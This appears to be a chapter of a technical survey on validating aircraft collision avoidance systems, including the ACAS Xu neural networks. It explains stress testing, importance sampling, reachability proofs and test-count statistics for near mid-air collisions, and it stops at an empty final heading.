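A late response can be worse than none. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve describes an encounter between two descending aircraft that both carry ACAS Xa. They pass 659 ft apart vertically if both pilots respond in the standard way, and 450 ft apart if one pilot ignores the advisories. If that pilot instead responds slowly, the pilot's aircraft has just begun to level off when the system reverses its advice and switches to a descend advisory. The other aircraft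 has already started to climb, and the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

The same work also simulates the table-based ACAS Xu, using its earlier guidance for keeping well clear of other traffic rather than its last-minute collision advisories. In one simulation, a drone meets another aircraft flying at the same speed on a course 45 degrees from its own, and the drone's remote pilot follows the guidance with a 12-second delay. The drone turns back and forth and never gets past the other aircraft. Shorter delays do not solve the problem. A faster drone gets past, but flies an extra 10.6 km. In one run with sensor errors and varying delays, the drone instead turns behind the other aircraft and flies only 3.3 km extra. A simulator that counts only NMACs would score all of these flights as successes.

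## How does guided search find failures that random sampling misses?

Random testing spends almost all its computing time on encounters that end harmlessly. Guided search uses the outcome of each simulation to choose the next one, so that later runs come closer to a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Testers use it to find failures that engineers can study and fix, and to estimate how often failures occur, after correcting for the search's bias toward dangerous encounters. As Katz and colleagues point out, neither random testing nor guided search necessarily tries every scenario, so neither can guarantee safety.

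### Adaptive stress testing

In an ordinary simulation, random numbers determine what each pilot does from second to second. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm chooses those numbers. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied this method to a prototype of ACAS X in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). The prototype gave vertical advisories and had no neural network. It was already very safe, with a risk ratio of 0.0028 in 1.5 million simulated encounters where both aircraft carried it, compared with 0.008 for TCAS. The remaining failures were rare, and the team wanted to know what they looked like.

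The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototype as compiled software, so the team could not read its internal state. The algorithm therefore works with seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. The same seed in the same situation produces the same next second of flight. A list of seeds, one per second, replays an entire encounter, and the algorithm can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds up to it.

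The algorithm collects a reward as the encounter unfolds. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, define it as

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in an NMAC} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p & \text{at every earlier second} \end{cases}$$

Here R_E is a fixed bonus, d is the miss distance, and p is the likelihood of that second's events under the encounter model. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so among encounters that end in an NMAC, the most likely one has the highest total. The bonus must be large enough that a likely near miss cannot outscore an unlikely NMAC. The miss distance guides the search. If every harmless encounter received the same penalty, whether the aircraft missed by 600 ft or six miles, the search would be little better than random sampling.

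### One round of tree search

The team used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from computer Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each node is a moment in the encounter. Suppose the algorithm is visiting the starting point for the tenth time. It may add a new seed only if the number already there is below 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits. For N = 10 the limit is about 3.5, and the starting point already has four seeds, so the algorithm has to reuse one. It picks the seed with the highest value of

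$$Q + 100\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where Q is the average total reward after that seed and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried it. The rewards here are invented:

| Seed | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus for exploring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −1,500 | 76 | −1,424 |
| B | 3 | −1,620 | 88 | −1,532 |
| C | 1 | −1,560 | 152 | −1,408 |
| D | 1 | −1,700 | 152 | −1,548 |

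Seed A has the best average, but C has the best score because the algorithm has tried it only once. The round then continues as follows:

1. The algorithm simulates the first second with seed C and reaches a moment that is already in the tree but has no seeds yet.
2. It draws a new seed there, simulates another second and adds the resulting moment to the tree.
3. It completes the encounter with random seeds, stopping at an NMAC or after 50 seconds.
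4. It adds up the rewards. If the total is −1,300, the average for seed C rises from −1,560 to −1,430, which makes C more attractive next time.

After 2,000 rounds, the starting point has about 320 seeds, and most of the effort has gone into the promising ones.

### What the search found

Lee and colleagues drew 100 two-aircraft starting situations from the Lincoln correlated model and ran 2,000 rounds of the search on each. The sensors were perfect, and the pilots always followed advisories, responding after 5 seconds to the first and after 3 seconds to later ones. The algorithm therefore controlled only the actions that pilots chose themselves. It found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of the 100 situations. In a second set of 100 cases, three aircraft flew towards the same point from equally spaced positions on a circle. With 1,000 rounds per case, the algorithm found an NMAC in 25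 of them.

The three-aircraft search found a fault in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about which will climb and which will descend. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others fly around it. In some of the NMACs, all three received conflicting messages and the system instructed them all to fly at the same vertical rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

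Many of the two-aircraft NMACs involved unfortunate timing, such as the aircraft crossing in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded. Others depended on a pilot accelerating hard against an advisory before obeying it, or climbing suddenly towards an aircraft that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues consider such behaviour extremely unlikely. They think it is even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the earlier alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic. Guided search finds weaknesses in the encounter model as well as in the controller, so someone has to judge whether each failure is realistic.

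The team also compared tree search with direct Monte Carlo sampling from the same starting points. They gave both methods the same computing time, which is fairer than the same number of simulations because tree search needs extra computation between runs. Tree search found more NMACs as the time limit rose, while direct sampling found none at any limit tried.

That comparison also shows that a longer search would have found NMACs from more of the starting points, with no change to the controller. The 18% is the share of starting points from which the algorithm found some path to an NMAC, however improbable, rather than a failure rate. One of these paths has a likelihood of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the encounter model. This likelihood is a probability density, so it is useful for ranking similar paths but not for calculating how often an NMAC would happen.

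For the other 82 starting points, Lee and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether no NMAC was possible or the algorithm did not search long enough. Tree search converges on the best path as the number of rounds grows without limit, but it is not guaranteed to find that path within 2,000 rounds. An unsuccessful search is still some evidence of safety if the same search, with the same settings, reliably finds faults that testers have planted in a similar controller.

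### Failures that only one system has

The 2018 article extends the method to failures that occur with one system but not with another. Two simulators run side by side with the same seeds, and the reward favours an NMAC in the first and a wide miss in the second. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting points and kept the ten best paths from each, for a total of 27,000. They found 28 paths, all operationally rare, on which ACAS X had an NMAC and TCAS did not. With the roles reversed, they found 39.

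Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that TCAS has the larger number, as it does in random simulations. But the paths are not independent, since several can share a starting point. The 28 paths came from 10 starting points and the 39 from 22. Neither the path counts nor the starting-point counts measure how much safer one system is in traffic.

In one of the 28 encounters, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 ft per second. ACAS X advises both to level off, but because of the pilots' delay, they cross in altitude before leveling off. ACAS X then strengthens its advisory in the original direction, which brings the aircraft back together and causes an NMAC. With TCAS instead, there is no advisory and the aircraft pass without an NMAC. ACAS X induced this NMAC, since the aircraft would also have passed without one if they had no collision avoidance system.

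The same approach would suit the 45 networks. The search would look for NMACs caused by the compression if the second simulator used the lookup table, and for induced NMACs if it used no controller.

### Minimising the miss distance

Adaptive stress testing needs random events to control during the flight. Bak and Tran's simulations of the 45 networks have none, because the sensors are perfect and the intruder flies straight, so the starting state determines everything that follows. A tester can instead treat the miss distance as a function of the starting state and use a standard optimisation method to minimise it. This is called falsification, because the aim is to disprove a claim of safety. Simulated annealing, for example, makes random changes to the starting state. It keeps every change that reduces the miss distance and, early in the search, some that increase it, so that it doesn't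 get stuck in a local minimum.

The measure of distance matters. Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point and call it a good measure, but it does not match the flat shape of the NMAC volume. An aircraft 150 ft directly above another is not in an NMAC, while two aircraft 490 ft apart at the same altitude are. A search that minimises straight-line distance would prefer the first case. A better measure is

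$$f = \min_t \max\left(\frac{h_t}{500}, \frac{v_t}{100}\right)$$

where h and v are the horizontal and vertical separations in feet at time t. It is below 1 exactly when an NMAC occurs, and gives 1.5 for the first case and 0.98 for the second.

Guided search is also difficult because a tiny change in the starting state can switch the advisory from a left turn to a right turn, so the miss distance may jump by hundreds of feet. Methods that improve the result in small steps can get stuck at such a jump.

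Falsification also tends to converge on a single failure, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. With the 45 networks, an optimiser would probably keep finding NMACs between a slow ownship and a fast intruder, and miss the fast-ownship case that Bak and Tran found by searching backwards. Restarting the search from widely separated points, or excluding regions where it has already found failures, reduces this risk.

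### Following the network's gradient

For an open-loop property, a tester who has the network's weights can search faster. Take property 3, which forbids clear of conflict when a fast intruder is nearly head-on. Let g be the score for clear of conflict minus the lowest of the other four scores. Lower scores are better, so the network violates the property wherever g is zero or less. The gradient of g shows how it changes with each of the five inputs. The tester repeatedly applies

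$$x \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(x - \eta\,\nabla g(x)\right)$$

where η is the step size and "clip" moves any input that has left its permitted range back to the nearest limit.

Guided search can fail on the small network from the section on single decisions, whose output y is the absolute value of x. Suppose x ranges from −0.4 to 1 and the property requires y to stay below 0.5, so the search tries to increase y. Starting from x = 0.2 with steps of 0.15, it moves to 0.35 and then to 0.5, which is a counterexample. Starting from −0.1, it moves left to the limit at −0.4, where y is 0.4, and stops without finding one. With a random start, the search succeeds about 71% of the time, while a single random input violates the property 36% of the time. The advantage can be much larger with five inputs and a small violating region.

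A gradient search that finds no violation does not prove the property, but it is fast enough to be worth running before a solver. Gradient search is less useful in closed-loop tests because, away from a boundary between advisories, a small change in the inputs leaves the advisory unchanged. The gradient of the miss distance therefore does not show how to make the network choose a different turn.

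### Estimating a rare failure rate

None of the methods so far gives a failure rate. Importance sampling does, by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they occur in traffic and then giving each one a smaller weight:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i n_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here p is the probability of encounter x in the traffic model, q is its probability in the test, and n is 1 for an NMAC and 0 otherwise. Julian and colleagues weight their simulated encounters on the same principle, but their formula divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. The two formulas agree in large samples because the weights average 1.

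Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves a slow ownship and a fast intruder, that 10% of these end in an NMAC, and that no others do. The true rate is then 1 in 10,000. A plain random test of 10,000 encounters would produce one NMAC on average and would have a 37% chance of producing none. If the tester instead draws half of the 10,000 encounters from the slow-ownship, fast-intruder group, about 500 will end in an NMAC. Each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so the estimated rate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 10,000, with a random error of about 4%. Plain sampling would need about 5.3 million encounters to be as precise.

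The ideal test would draw only encounters that fail, in proportion to their probability in traffic. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single encounter would give that rate exactly. But *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation* (2020) explains that constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure rate.

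### A precise but wrong estimate

Now suppose that one in 5,000 ordinary encounters also fails, so the true failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The tester doesn't know about these failures and draws slow-ownship encounters 99.99% of the time. In a test of 10,000 encounters, about 1,000 end in an NMAC, each with a weight of roughly 0.001. The estimate is 1 in 10,000, a third of the true rate, with an apparent error of 3%.

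The method is still unbiased in theory, because every encounter that can fail has some chance of being drawn. Averaged over a huge number of tests, its estimates would be correct. But each test includes only about one ordinary encounter, with a weight of 9,990. Roughly one test in 5,000 would include an ordinary failure, and that test's estimate would be close to 100%. Almost all the other estimates would be far too low.

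Testers can detect the problem from the weights, which should average 1 over all encounters, including the harmless ones. If the test includes no ordinary encounter, they average 0.001. If it includes one, that encounter has 99.9% of the total weight. A simple safeguard is to draw half the test from the unaltered traffic model, because then no weight can exceed 2. In this example, about 5,000 of the encounters would be ordinary, and on average one of them would fail.

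### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method chooses the sampling distribution automatically. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, describe it as adaptive importance sampling. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters θ, runs a batch of encounters, and then sets the parameters to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_i w_i n_i \log q(x_i;\theta)$$

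Only failures count in this sum, so the new distribution is the member of the family that best fits the weighted failures. The tester draws the next batch from it and repeats the process.

In the example, the only parameter is the share of slow-ownship encounters, and the formula sets it to their weighted share of the failures. A first batch of 10,000 encounters at traffic frequencies contains, on average, one slow-ownship failure and two ordinary ones, so the share would become one third. But there is a 5% chance that the batch contains no failures, which makes the estimate zero and leaves no failures to fit the share to. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) identifies this as a major challenge and notes that researchers have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance. Testers often start with an easier target, such as passing within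 2,000 ft, and tighten it batch by batch.

There is also a 9% chance that all the failures in the first batch involve slow ownships. Later batches then contain only encounters with slow ownships, and the estimate settles at a third of the true rate.

Long encounters are also a problem, because an encounter's weight is the product of the weights for each second. If each second's events are 1.25 times as likely in the test as in traffic, the weight after 50 seconds is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 0.000014. A few encounters with much larger weights can then dominate the estimate. Chan and Kroese report in *Improved Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* that this makes the cross-entropy estimate unreliable in some problems with many variables.

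Delecki and colleagues try to avoid this by training a neural network to choose the sampling distribution each second based on the current state. When they tested a controller that has to keep a pendulum upright, all 200 plain random runs were safe, while their method found failures on both sides.

### Results on ACAS Xu networks

*Symbolic Parallel Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Program Analysis* (Luo, Filieri and Zhou, 2020) uses a solver to find inputs that satisfy a condition, then builds the sampling distribution around them. In an artificial problem with two equally probable regions, when sampling started from a single solution, most samples were still in one region after 100 rounds, so an estimate from those samples alone could be only about half the true value. Starting from several different solutions covered both regions.

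They also tested the method on an ACAS Xu network with a single hidden layer of five neurons instead of six layers of 50. With a million samples, it estimated the probabilities of six randomly chosen activation patterns, meaning combinations of active and inactive neurons, more accurately than plain Monte Carlo. The test did not estimate the probability of a safety violation.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) uses sampling to guide an analysis of standard-size networks. The analysis computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of violating property 2, and the gap between them shows the remaining uncertainty. This gap was narrower in every case than the one produced by a competing tool, ProbStar, with similar running times. A third method timed out on all the networks.

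However, the paper describes a violation as clear of conflict having the lowest score, when in the original property it is a violation for clear of conflict to have the highest score. If the experiments follow the paper's wording, the bounds apply to the probability that the network chooses clear of conflict, which is the sensible advisory for a distant intruder.

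## Can every possible encounter be covered?

Researchers have proved that neural controllers avoid every near mid-air collision (NMAC) from certain starting positions, at certain fixed speeds, and across one narrow band of high ownship speeds. No one can prove the 45 networks safe over their whole operating range, because Bak and Tran found encounters within it that end in an NMAC even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

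A closed-loop proof tracks whole regions of states instead of single flights, either forward from the start of an encounter or backward from a collision. Both versions are called reachability analysis because they compute which states the aircraft can reach.

### Forward from the start

Julian and Kochenderfer developed a forward method for their open-source systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS:

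1. Divide the state space into small cells. For each cell, use a solver to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere inside it.
2. Mark every cell in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell and each of its possible advisories, calculate a box that contains every state the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Mark every cell that any of these boxes touches, and repeat from step 3.

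If the method marks a cell inside the NMAC zone, the proof fails. If the set of marked cells stops changing and includes none in that zone, no NMAC can happen, however long the encounter lasts.

The marked region grows faster than the real one. Suppose cells are 100 ft wide and the intruder is between 1,000 and 1,100 ft away. It closes at 150 ft/s for three seconds, after which the ownship's turn starts to open the gap. After one second, the true distance is between 850 and 950 ft. This range touches two cells, so the method marks everything from 800 to 1,000 ft. It marks 600 to 900 ft after two seconds and 400 to 800 ft after three. The method then reports a possible NMAC, although the aircraft never come closer than 550 ft.

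The advisories add a second error. If a cell contains a boundary between left-turn and right-turn advisories, the method has to allow both turns from every point in the cell. The analysis can then include a path that turns left, right and left again until it meets the intruder, even if no real flight would follow it. Smaller cells reduce both errors, but halving their width in all three dimensions produces eight times as many cells.

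### The HorizontalCAS proof

HorizontalCAS has only three continuous inputs, because both aircraft fly at fixed speeds. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to take the intruder's position as x and y coordinates instead of distance and bearing, which gives tighter boxes. They still needed 74.1 million cells. Checking five advisories for each of the 40 networks in every cell required 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time.

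The method started 80 seconds before the aircraft lost vertical separation, with every cell marked. It then cleared a zone around the ownship, and the marked set stopped changing 115 seconds after separation was lost. This proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 ft apart.

That result assumes the intruder flies exactly straight and the ownship turns at exactly the advised rate (for a strong turn, 3.5 degrees per second here instead of the usual 3). When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed slightly different turn rates, the method reached an NMAC. They then retrained the networks from a table with a lower penalty for alerts. The new networks alert more often, and the proof holds for them even if either aircraft's turn rate is off by up to 0.2 degrees per second, which is a small fraction of the rate of an ordinary turn by an intruder.

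Two other attempts failed. With both aircraft at the same speed, the accumulated errors let the imaginary intruder move closer every second until it reached the ownship. With position errors of up to 5% of the distance, the solver took about 100 times as long, and many cells allowed both strong left and strong right whatever the previous advisory had been. Neither failure proves that a real NMAC exists, since the method can't distinguish a real path from an imaginary one.

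A failed proof can still help identify a repair. VerticalCAS passed verification when pilots responded at once and the intruder flew level, but a three-second delay made near mid-air collisions (NMACs) reachable. The network could reverse its advice while the pilot was still following an older advisory, then reverse it again. A rule forbidding a second reversal removed the NMACs.

### Forward proofs on the original networks

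Clavière and colleagues applied a forward method to the ACAS Xu networks themselves, with both aircraft at the same altitude and speeds of 700 and 600 ft/s. The intruder first appears on a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship. They divided the circle into 629 arcs and the possible headings into 316 slices, giving 198,764 starting regions. Unlike Julian and Kochenderfer, they computed boxes that cover every instant between two decisions, so an NMAC between decisions cannot go undetected.

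Each region can split into as many as five every second, one per advisory. To limit the number, Clavière and colleagues merged the closest regions that shared an advisory until no more than five remained. Merging saves time but makes the regions larger. When a starting region failed, they cut it into eight and tried again, up to twice.

After about 12 days of computing, they had proved 90.3% of the starting states safe. The share was about 75% when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and 85–100% elsewhere. Some of the remaining states are unsafe for any controller. In their model, an advisory takes effect one second after the sensors take their readings, and in an exactly head-on encounter that delay is enough to make an NMAC unavoidable, as in the earlier 8,000 ft example. They suggest that a monitor use the map of unproved states in flight and switch to a more robust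 controller whenever an encounter starts in one of them.

In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proposed ten closed-loop properties as a counterpart to the ten open-loop ones. Each property describes one encounter between aircraft at the same altitude and requires them to stay at least 500 ft apart.

| Case | Intruder's bearing | Intruder's relative heading | Distance (ft) | Ownship (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) |
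|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Left abeam | 90° left | 25° right | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 |
| 2. Intruder tail chase | behind | same | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 |
| 3. Right gaining | 135° right | 21° left | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
| 4. Left gaining | 135° left | 31° right | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 |
| 5. Left closing | 45° left | 14° right | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 |
| 6. Right abeam | 90° right | 36° left | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 |
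| 7. Right isosceles | 67.5° right | 45° left | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 |
| 8. Right closing | 45° right | 43° left | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 |
| 9. Ownship tail chase | ahead | same | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 |
| 10. Head-on | ahead | opposite | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

In each case the ownship can start anywhere in a rectangle that extends 5,000 ft to either side of the stated point and 200 ft ahead of and behind it. The speeds and headings are fixed. Each case uses only the five networks for equal altitude, and they give an advisory every two seconds instead of every second.

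Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten cases. Both use star sets, which fit the real regions more closely than boxes do, and both track which region goes with which advisory. If two advisories are possible at every step, this tracking leaves 512 regions after ten steps, while combining every region with every advisory would leave 781,250. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per case and NNV took 39 hours. About 520,000 simulations could be run in 172 seconds, but they would prove nothing about the starting points between those simulated.

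However, the two tools did not always compute the same flight. In the intruder tail chase, their simulated ownship positions differed sideways by 243 ft on average, because small numerical differences led to different advisories. nnenum replaces the nonlinear relation between positions and network inputs with local linear approximations, so its proofs depend on those approximations being accurate enough.

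The ten cases are also easier than they look. In the head-on case, only about a tenth of the starting rectangle would lead to an NMAC if neither aircraft turned. In Case 3, the aircraft would pass about 4,500 ft apart at the listed speeds without any advisory. The ownship would need to fly at 116 ft/s instead of 100 to be on a collision course.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues note that they proved entire regions safe where the intruder comes from the side, while Clavière and colleagues proved 75%. But the intruders in the Manzanas Lopez study start on a single heading and more than 38,000 ft away, which gives the controller far more time than an intruder that appears at 8,000 ft. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues state that their ten cases are not meant to cover the whole state space.

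### One step at a time

Another approach checks the controller's decisions one at a time instead of following the encounter. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) calls an advisory "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one second and still escape with one of the strongest available manoeuvres. If an encounter starts in a safeable state and the controller always chooses a safeable advisory when one exists, then another safeable advisory will exist a second later, and so on until the encounter ends. Many separate checks of single decisions can therefore provide a closed-loop guarantee.

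They applied this to an early version of VerticalCAS, approximating the curved edges of the safeable regions with straight lines so that the solver Reluplex could handle them. Of 42,032 queries, 3,957 produced a counterexample, and in most of these the network gave "clear of conflict". Counterexamples were most common about seven seconds before the aircraft would lose horizontal separation. A counterexample here is an advisory after which escape is no longer guaranteed in the worst case, but it does not necessarily lead to a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

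The same idea can handle an intruder that tries to cause a collision. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues built a simple game in which the intruder steers towards the ownship but has only three-quarters of the ownship's vertical acceleration. They divided the state space into 23.2 million cubes. In about 185,000 of these, the next action decides whether the ownship can still be sure of escaping. They proved the network safe in only 21,400 of these critical cubes and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. In a random sample, 9.9% of scenarios visited a critical cube, so most simulated games would not have tested these decisions.

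### Backward from the collision

Bak and Tran work backward from the NMACs to find how the aircraft could have reached them. They also change the controller so that, before each decision, it rounds the relative position, heading and speeds to a grid and gives the network the rounded values. With a 500 ft grid, an intruder 7,020 ft ahead and 130 ft to the left counts as 7,250 ft ahead and 250 ft to the left. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so the program can run it on each one without a solver, and the size and type of the network hardly matter.

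Since only relative positions count, the method places the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of the NMAC. It then divides all the possible NMACs into partitions:

| Variable | Grid step | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
| ownship position, within 500 ft of the intruder | 500 ft squares | 4 |
| ownship speed, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 11 |
| intruder speed, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 100 ft/s | 12 |
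| ownship heading, full circle | 1.5° | 240 |
| last advisory | – | 5 |
| same altitude throughout, or τ counting down to zero | – | 2 |

The product is 4 × 11 × 12 × 240 × 5 × 2 = 1,267,200 partitions. For each one, the method works as follows:

1. Undo the last second of flight. If the last advisory was strong right, turn the ownship back 3 degrees to the left and move both aircraft back along their paths. This gives the exact set of states one second earlier.
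2. List the grid points that states in this set could round to.
3. At each grid point, run the network for each of the five possible earlier advisories. Keep the point only if the network's output is strong right, because otherwise the aircraft would not have flown this way.
4. If a surviving state lies beyond the networks' range of 60,760 ft, the method has found a complete path from a normal start to an NMAC.
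5. Otherwise, repeat from step 1 with the surviving states. If none survive, no encounter can end in this partition.

Step 1 adds no error because a turn at a constant rate is linear when positions and velocities are written as x and y components. A flat-sided region therefore maps exactly onto another flat-sided region. This is the main advantage over the forward methods above, whose boxes grow every second. The search is also more efficient because it visits only states that lead to a collision.

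A path found in this way belongs to the rounded controller, so Bak and Tran rerun the encounter from the same starting state with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft pass safely, Bak and Tran halve one of the grid steps and search again. They prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a failure of the original one. Their argument is that if a whole neighbourhood of starting states leads to an NMAC through the same advisories, it ends in a region of some definite size, and a fine enough partition will have a cell that fits inside that region. For failures that occupy no such neighbourhood, the guarantee holds only because computer numbers have limited precision, and the search could take impractically long.

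### What the search found

With the coarse grid, the search usually found a failure in less than a minute, and the first failures it found also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran publish four traces. In the table, speeds are in feet per second and distances in feet. The last column, calculated from the published starting states, shows how close the aircraft would have come horizontally if neither had turned.

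| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance at the NMAC | Closest distance in straight flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140.4 | 1,113.2 | 309 | about 490 |
| tail chase | 114.3 | 1,100.3 | 254 | about 4,300 |
| fast ownship, altitude changing | 964.1 | 1,198.4 | 498.5 | about 4,700 |
| slow intruder | 110.8 | 390.1 | 471 | about 75 |

In the tail chase, the intruder starts behind the ownship and slightly to its left, on a course that will cross well behind it. At a distance of 54,540 ft, the network advises a weak right turn. It then keeps the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees and into the intruder's path. If the controller had done nothing, the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 ft apart, so the advisories caused this near mid-air collision (NMAC).

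The fast-ownship case is also an induced NMAC. In straight flight, the aircraft would pass each other after 39 seconds and be more than nine nautical miles apart when they reached the same altitude at 75 seconds. Instead, the network keeps turning the ownship right until it flies almost parallel to the intruder, and the two slowly converge. The final distance is only 1.5 ft inside the NMAC limit, so a small change to the encounter might remove the violation, but the controller still brought the aircraft very close together in an otherwise harmless encounter.

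In the slow-intruder case, the aircraft are on a collision course. The network starts a weak left turn at 35,436 ft and holds it for 86 seconds, by which time the intruder is almost directly behind. The intruder's bearing then changes from −179.29 to 179.39 degrees. The true change is only 1.3 degrees, but the network's input jumps from one end of its range to the other. At that moment the advisory switches from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are in an NMAC.

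Bak and Tran think the jump between −180 and 180 degrees is the likely cause. The two angles are the same direction, but the network isn't built to treat them that way. If the ownship had continued its weak left turn, the aircraft would have passed about 700 ft apart, which supports their explanation. Position coordinates like those in the retrained HorizontalCAS networks have no such jump.

Random sampling missed the more extreme failures that the backward search found. In the 150 million random flights with both aircraft at the same altitude, the slowest intruder in any reported near mid-air collision (NMAC) flew at 927.6 ft/s, while the backward search found one at 390.1 ft/s. When altitude changed, the fastest ownship in a failure found by random sampling flew at 343 ft/s, compared with 964.1 ft/s for the backward search.

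### The part that could be proved

Many of the failures combined a slow ownship with a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next tried only ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They also halved the steps for position and speed to 250 ft and 50 ft/s, which gave about 3.7 million partitions (16 × 4 × 24 × 240 × 5 × 2). All of them were proved safe in about 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. When they tried 950 to 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed, and refining the grid led to the counterexample at 964.1 ft/s.

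The proof covers speeds from about 590 to 710 knots. Few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, and most of that range is above the top starting speed in the Lincoln correlated encounter model. The proof therefore mainly shows that the method can handle a range of speeds for both aircraft at once. Bak and Tran believe no earlier proof had done this for these networks.

They also tested the ACAS Xu networks at the two fixed speeds from the HorizontalCAS study. All 38,400 partitions were safe, and the check took 60.6 seconds. They compare this with the 227 processor-hours of the forward proof, but the 60.6 seconds is elapsed time. If all 128 processors were busy throughout, the check used about two processor-hours, roughly a hundredth of what the forward proof used, even though the networks were larger.

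### What the proof leaves out

The proof applies to the controller that rounds its inputs. The original networks could give a different advisory between the grid points, and Bak and Tran warn that the original may be unsafe even if the rounded system is safe. Installing the rounding in the aircraft would solve this problem, and they suggest it could make certification easier with a small loss in performance. The controller would then behave like a very large table whose entries the network computes when needed.

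Even with the rounding installed, the proof holds only if the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. Every encounter must also start with the intruder more than ten nautical miles away, so the proof doesn't cover an intruder that the sensors detect late, as in the study by Clavière and colleagues.

Checking for NMACs only once a second matters less here than in a simulation, because the proof covers every starting distance. If one flight has an NMAC between two checks, another flight that starts a fraction of a second earlier will usually have it at a check. An NMAC is missed only if the different timing also changes the advisories enough to prevent it. Bak and Tran suggest closing this gap completely by enlarging the regions to cover the motion between checks. *Verification of Neural Network Control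 Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) studies the harder case of a controller that updates continuously, but for a taxiing aircraft.

Later studies have used these results. Sheikhi and Bak's 2023 benchmark adds turning intruders, but its reported results come from simulations, not proofs. Christensen and colleagues return to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS to pursue a repair that keeps the network and stores the table's answer wherever the network is known to disagree with it.

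## How much confidence does a number of tests give?

A proof covers only the conditions it assumes, so a claim of safety outside them depends on counting test results. If a controller completes 1.5 million independent encounters without a near mid-air collision (NMAC), a tester can say with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about two encounters per million. Lowering that limit to one in a billion takes about 3 billion encounters without an NMAC. Both figures apply only to encounters like those in the test.

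### A test with no failures

Suppose each encounter ends in an NMAC with probability p, whatever happens in the others. One encounter then ends safely with probability 1 − p, and n encounters all end safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rules out any value of p that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

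For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean encounters | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million |
| 500,000 | 6 per million |
| 1.5 million | 2 per million |
| 150 million | 0.02 per million |
| 3 billion | 0.001 per million (one in a billion) |

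Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% replaces the 3 with 4.6, so it takes only about 1.5 times as many encounters. Showing a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many encounters at any confidence level.

The 95% describes the testing method. If the true violation rate were above two per million, fewer than 5% of such test series would find no violations. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this controller's rate is below two per million, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

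Katz and colleagues also estimate that billions of encounters are needed for a rate of one in a billion. Computing time depends on the simulator. Stroeve's simulation of ACAS Xa took almost seven hours per million runs, so 3 billion runs would take about 2.4 years on the same computer. The simpler simulations that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues timed would finish in under two weeks.

### A test with some failures

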